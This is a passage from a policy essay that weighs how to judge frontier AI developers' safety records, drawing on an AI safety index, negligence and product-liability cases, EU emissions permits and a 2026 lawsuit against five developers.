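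The charges in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) and the rest of its campaign are more specific. As Constantin summarises them, Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anyone can check these charges against documents without estimating a probability. The statement says that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. That word is doubtful, at least for 2026, because the company posts the recent versions of its policy with the changes marked.

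This kind of test is also the easiest to pass without making anyone safer. Anthropic could address most of the statement's text by withdrawing its warnings and no longer describing itself as a safety company, but its models would be as dangerous as before.

Anthropic has answered criticism in several ways this autumn. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, the company ranked itself against its competitors, saying that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. It answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices. In the essay he published at the end of November, Amodei returned to net impact, writing that a company run as he intended could lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Anthropic doesn't claim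 in any of these answers that it has done the best it could. Amodei comes nearest to the subject when he admits that the company has surely made many mistakes.

### How a company can come first and get a C+

An index assesses every company on the same questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes the best-known one, the *AI Safety Index*. For the Winter 2025 edition, published in December 2025, the institute's staff collected evidence on eight developers from public documents and a questionnaire. The evidence covered 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A panel of independent experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

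Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI also got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D or a D−. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people, no company did better than a D.

A company can rank first with a poor grade because the experts graded on an absolute scale rather than on a curve. On the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1, a hypothetical company with three Bs, two Cs and a D would average 14 ÷ 6, or about 2.3, which is a C+. If every rival had two Cs and four Ds, they would average 1.3, and the company would lead by a full grade. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, and Anthony Aguirre, its chief executive, both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic isn't safe. Their signatures are consistent with the institute ranking Anthropic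 first.

Averaging has a drawback when one area matters far more than the others. The invented company's Bs in governance and information sharing make up for its D, even if the D is for failing to plan for an AI that could kill everyone. Capping the overall grade at the lowest grade in any area would have given all eight real companies a D or worse. That may be a fairer description of the danger, but it is less help to a customer choosing between them. Disclosure is also easier than improving safety, and a company can raise its grade by filling in the questionnaire and publishing its existing procedures, without changing how it trains or tests anything.

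The grades don't measure how far a company fell short of the best it could do, because the experts judged what safety needs, not what each company could manage. One could estimate that gap better by taking the highest grade any company achieved in each area and asking the others why they fell below it. If OpenAI can get a B for risk assessment, Google can hardly claim that a B is impossible. But this method doesn't help where the whole industry does badly, because a company with a D for existential safety would show no gap if D were the highest grade.

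### What courts and regulators compare

Judges have long dealt with the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. In most negligence cases, the claimant has to show but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), three night watchmen went to a hospital vomiting after they drank some tea. The doctor on duty didn't see them and told them to go home and call their own doctors. One of them died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge found that the hospital had been negligent but did not have to pay damages, because the man would have died even with proper treatment.

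In such a case, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the same hospital had acted carefully, which resembles the marginal effect. No judge would let the hospital argue that it saves more patients than it loses, or that a worse hospital would have stood on the site, because net impact is not a defence to a claim by a particular victim. But-for causation gives odd results when several causes are each sufficient, and courts then use other tests. A more basic limitation is that a claim for damages comes after the harm, so it is little help if the harm might leave nobody able to bring a claim.

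*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerns the excuse that everyone in the trade does the same. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the US Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast weather warnings, and other tugs had taken shelter. The two tugs had no working radio receivers, and their owners argued that hardly any tug operators supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually whatever people in a trade commonly do, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

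A frontier developer that cites industry practice is in the same position as the tug owners. Even if no company has a serious plan for controlling superhuman AI, lacking one may still be unreasonable. But Hand's ruling depended on cheap receivers already being on sale, so he could point to what the owners should have bought. A critic can likewise point to embedded evaluators or a waiting period before internal use, but nobody can yet point to a reliable method of controlling a superhuman system.

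In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the duty of care as a formula. A precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent times the size of that harm. Suppose a delay costs a developer $2 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points. The delay would save 80,000 lives in expectation at $25,000 each, far less than American regulators are normally willing to spend to save a life. The hard part would be persuading a court that 0.001 is the right figure.

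American product law builds the best available action into the definition of a defect. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on product liability, an influential summary published in 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative needn't have been on the market, but a claimant can't win with one that introduces dangers as great as the one it removes.

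The claimant normally has to prove all this, and for a frontier model that would be very hard, since outsiders can't retrain it to see whether another design works. But the California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once an injured claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Where a court treats an AI model as a product, this rule puts the burden on the developer, which has the computers to retrain the model and test other designs.

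Under European pollution law, companies face limits before anyone is hurt. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires large factories and power stations to have permits based on the "best available techniques". The "best" techniques are those most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if it exists at a scale that makes it economically and technically viable for the industry, and if an operator can reasonably obtain it, even if nobody in its own country uses it. The European Commission collects data from plants, governments, companies and environmental groups, and publishes the emission levels that plants achieve with these techniques. Regulators then write limits into the permits.

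Two features of this system would help with AI companies. First, officials judge what is viable for the industry, so a single operator can't avoid the requirement because it is short of money or has signed an awkward contract. If an operator's site makes compliance disproportionately expensive, it can ask for a weaker limit, but the regulator has to give reasons in public. Second, officials revise the techniques as the best plants improve, so companies know the requirement will rise.

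The system works because there are hundreds of similar plants whose emissions can be measured. There are perhaps ten frontier AI developers, and no instrument measures how likely their models are to escape control. If all ten lag, a method based on the best performers will repeat their failings, as an index does. The directive's definition partly allows for this, because a technique can count as available before anyone in the industry has adopted it, if it has been developed at sufficient scale.

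### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

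California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A court can order a business to stop such a practice and to return money, but it can't award damages, so the law suits plaintiffs who mainly want an order. Judges have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs the harm a practice does to its victims against its usefulness. Under that test, AI companies would presumably cite benefits to medicine, science and economic growth. A private plaintiff also has to show that it has lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main complaint is about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

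The case is only weeks old, and a court will have to decide whether the plaintiffs may sue at all before it considers the danger. The suit is unlikely to succeed, because courts are usually reluctant to halt an industry on general words such as "unfair". It is still interesting because it names five companies, so none of them can answer that stopping would only hand the work to the other four. They could still point to Chinese developers and to American ones that nobody has sued, but that replaceability argument is weaker than the one each could make if it were sued alone.

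The nonprofits also didn't have to decide which of the five companies is worst. They ask for the same order against all of them, so a company gains nothing in this suit by being a little more careful than the others. The companies could reasonably object that this removes a reason to be careful. A court could address this objection by setting conditions under which development may continue, which would be closer to a permit than a ban.

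### Whether the most careful company pays the most

People who defend Anthropic often worry that judging companies by the best action open to them punishes those that profess the most concern about AI's risks. A company with a large safety team and leaders who talk about extinction seems to have many good options, so critics find many that it hasn't taken. Critics give up on a company whose leaders laugh at the subject, because it seems to have few good options. If the standard works this way, it gives new companies a reason to make no promises and to avoid hiring people who care about the risks.

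The worry is justified if critics count only what a company's present leaders would be willing to do. Suppose a careful and a careless developer work in the same world, where the chance of a good outcome is 72%. The figures below give that chance if only one of them improved.

| | Actual chance | Best its leaders would carry through | Best its resources allow | Gap by willingness | Gap by resources |
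|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 72% | 78% | 80% | 6 | 8 |
| Careless developer | 72% | 74% | 84% | 2 | 12 |

If a developer's best action is limited to what its leaders are willing to do, a careless developer comes closer to its best than a careful one, because its leaders would do very little. If the best action is instead whatever the developer's resources allow, the careless developer falls further short, because it has skipped precautions that would be easy to take. Possibilists would use the second standard, and European regulators use it to decide whether a technique is available, so a factory owner who dislikes filters doesn't get a weaker permit. To avoid favoring carelessness, critics can apply the same standard to every company with similar resources, and the careful company will then usually come out ahead.

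The bar can be high, so long as it is the same for xAI as for Anthropic. One LessWrong commenter in 2024, for example, wanted a responsible company to be well above barely net positive. Smaller companies may reasonably get more time or cheaper ways to comply, but they shouldn't be allowed to take larger risks with other people's lives.

The law treats a company's promises separately from the duties it shares with other companies. A manufacturer that calls its car the safest on the road owes buyers the same working brakes as every other manufacturer, but buyers may also sue it over the claim. Critics of Anthropic could likewise keep two lists, one of precautions that apply to every frontier developer and one of things Anthropic said it would do. *The MisAnthropic Statement* mixes the two. The preamble's reason for singling Anthropic out is that it alone presents itself as a safety company,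 but racing to build self-improving AI is just as dangerous when a company has never called itself safe.

The amount of criticism a company gets is a poor guide to how badly it behaves, because critics sensibly target companies they expect to answer. Calvin, for example, got a long reply from a chief executive within two days. Suppose a campaign against a careful company has a 20% chance of bringing about a change worth 2 points, and one against a careless company has a 2% chance of a change worth 10. The first has an expected value of 0.4 points and the second only 0.2, though the careless company has far more to put right. A reader who only counts open letters will conclude that Anthropic is the worst developer, and a company may conclude that it should say less in public. Laws that require every developer to publish the same information would remove much of the advantage of keeping quiet.
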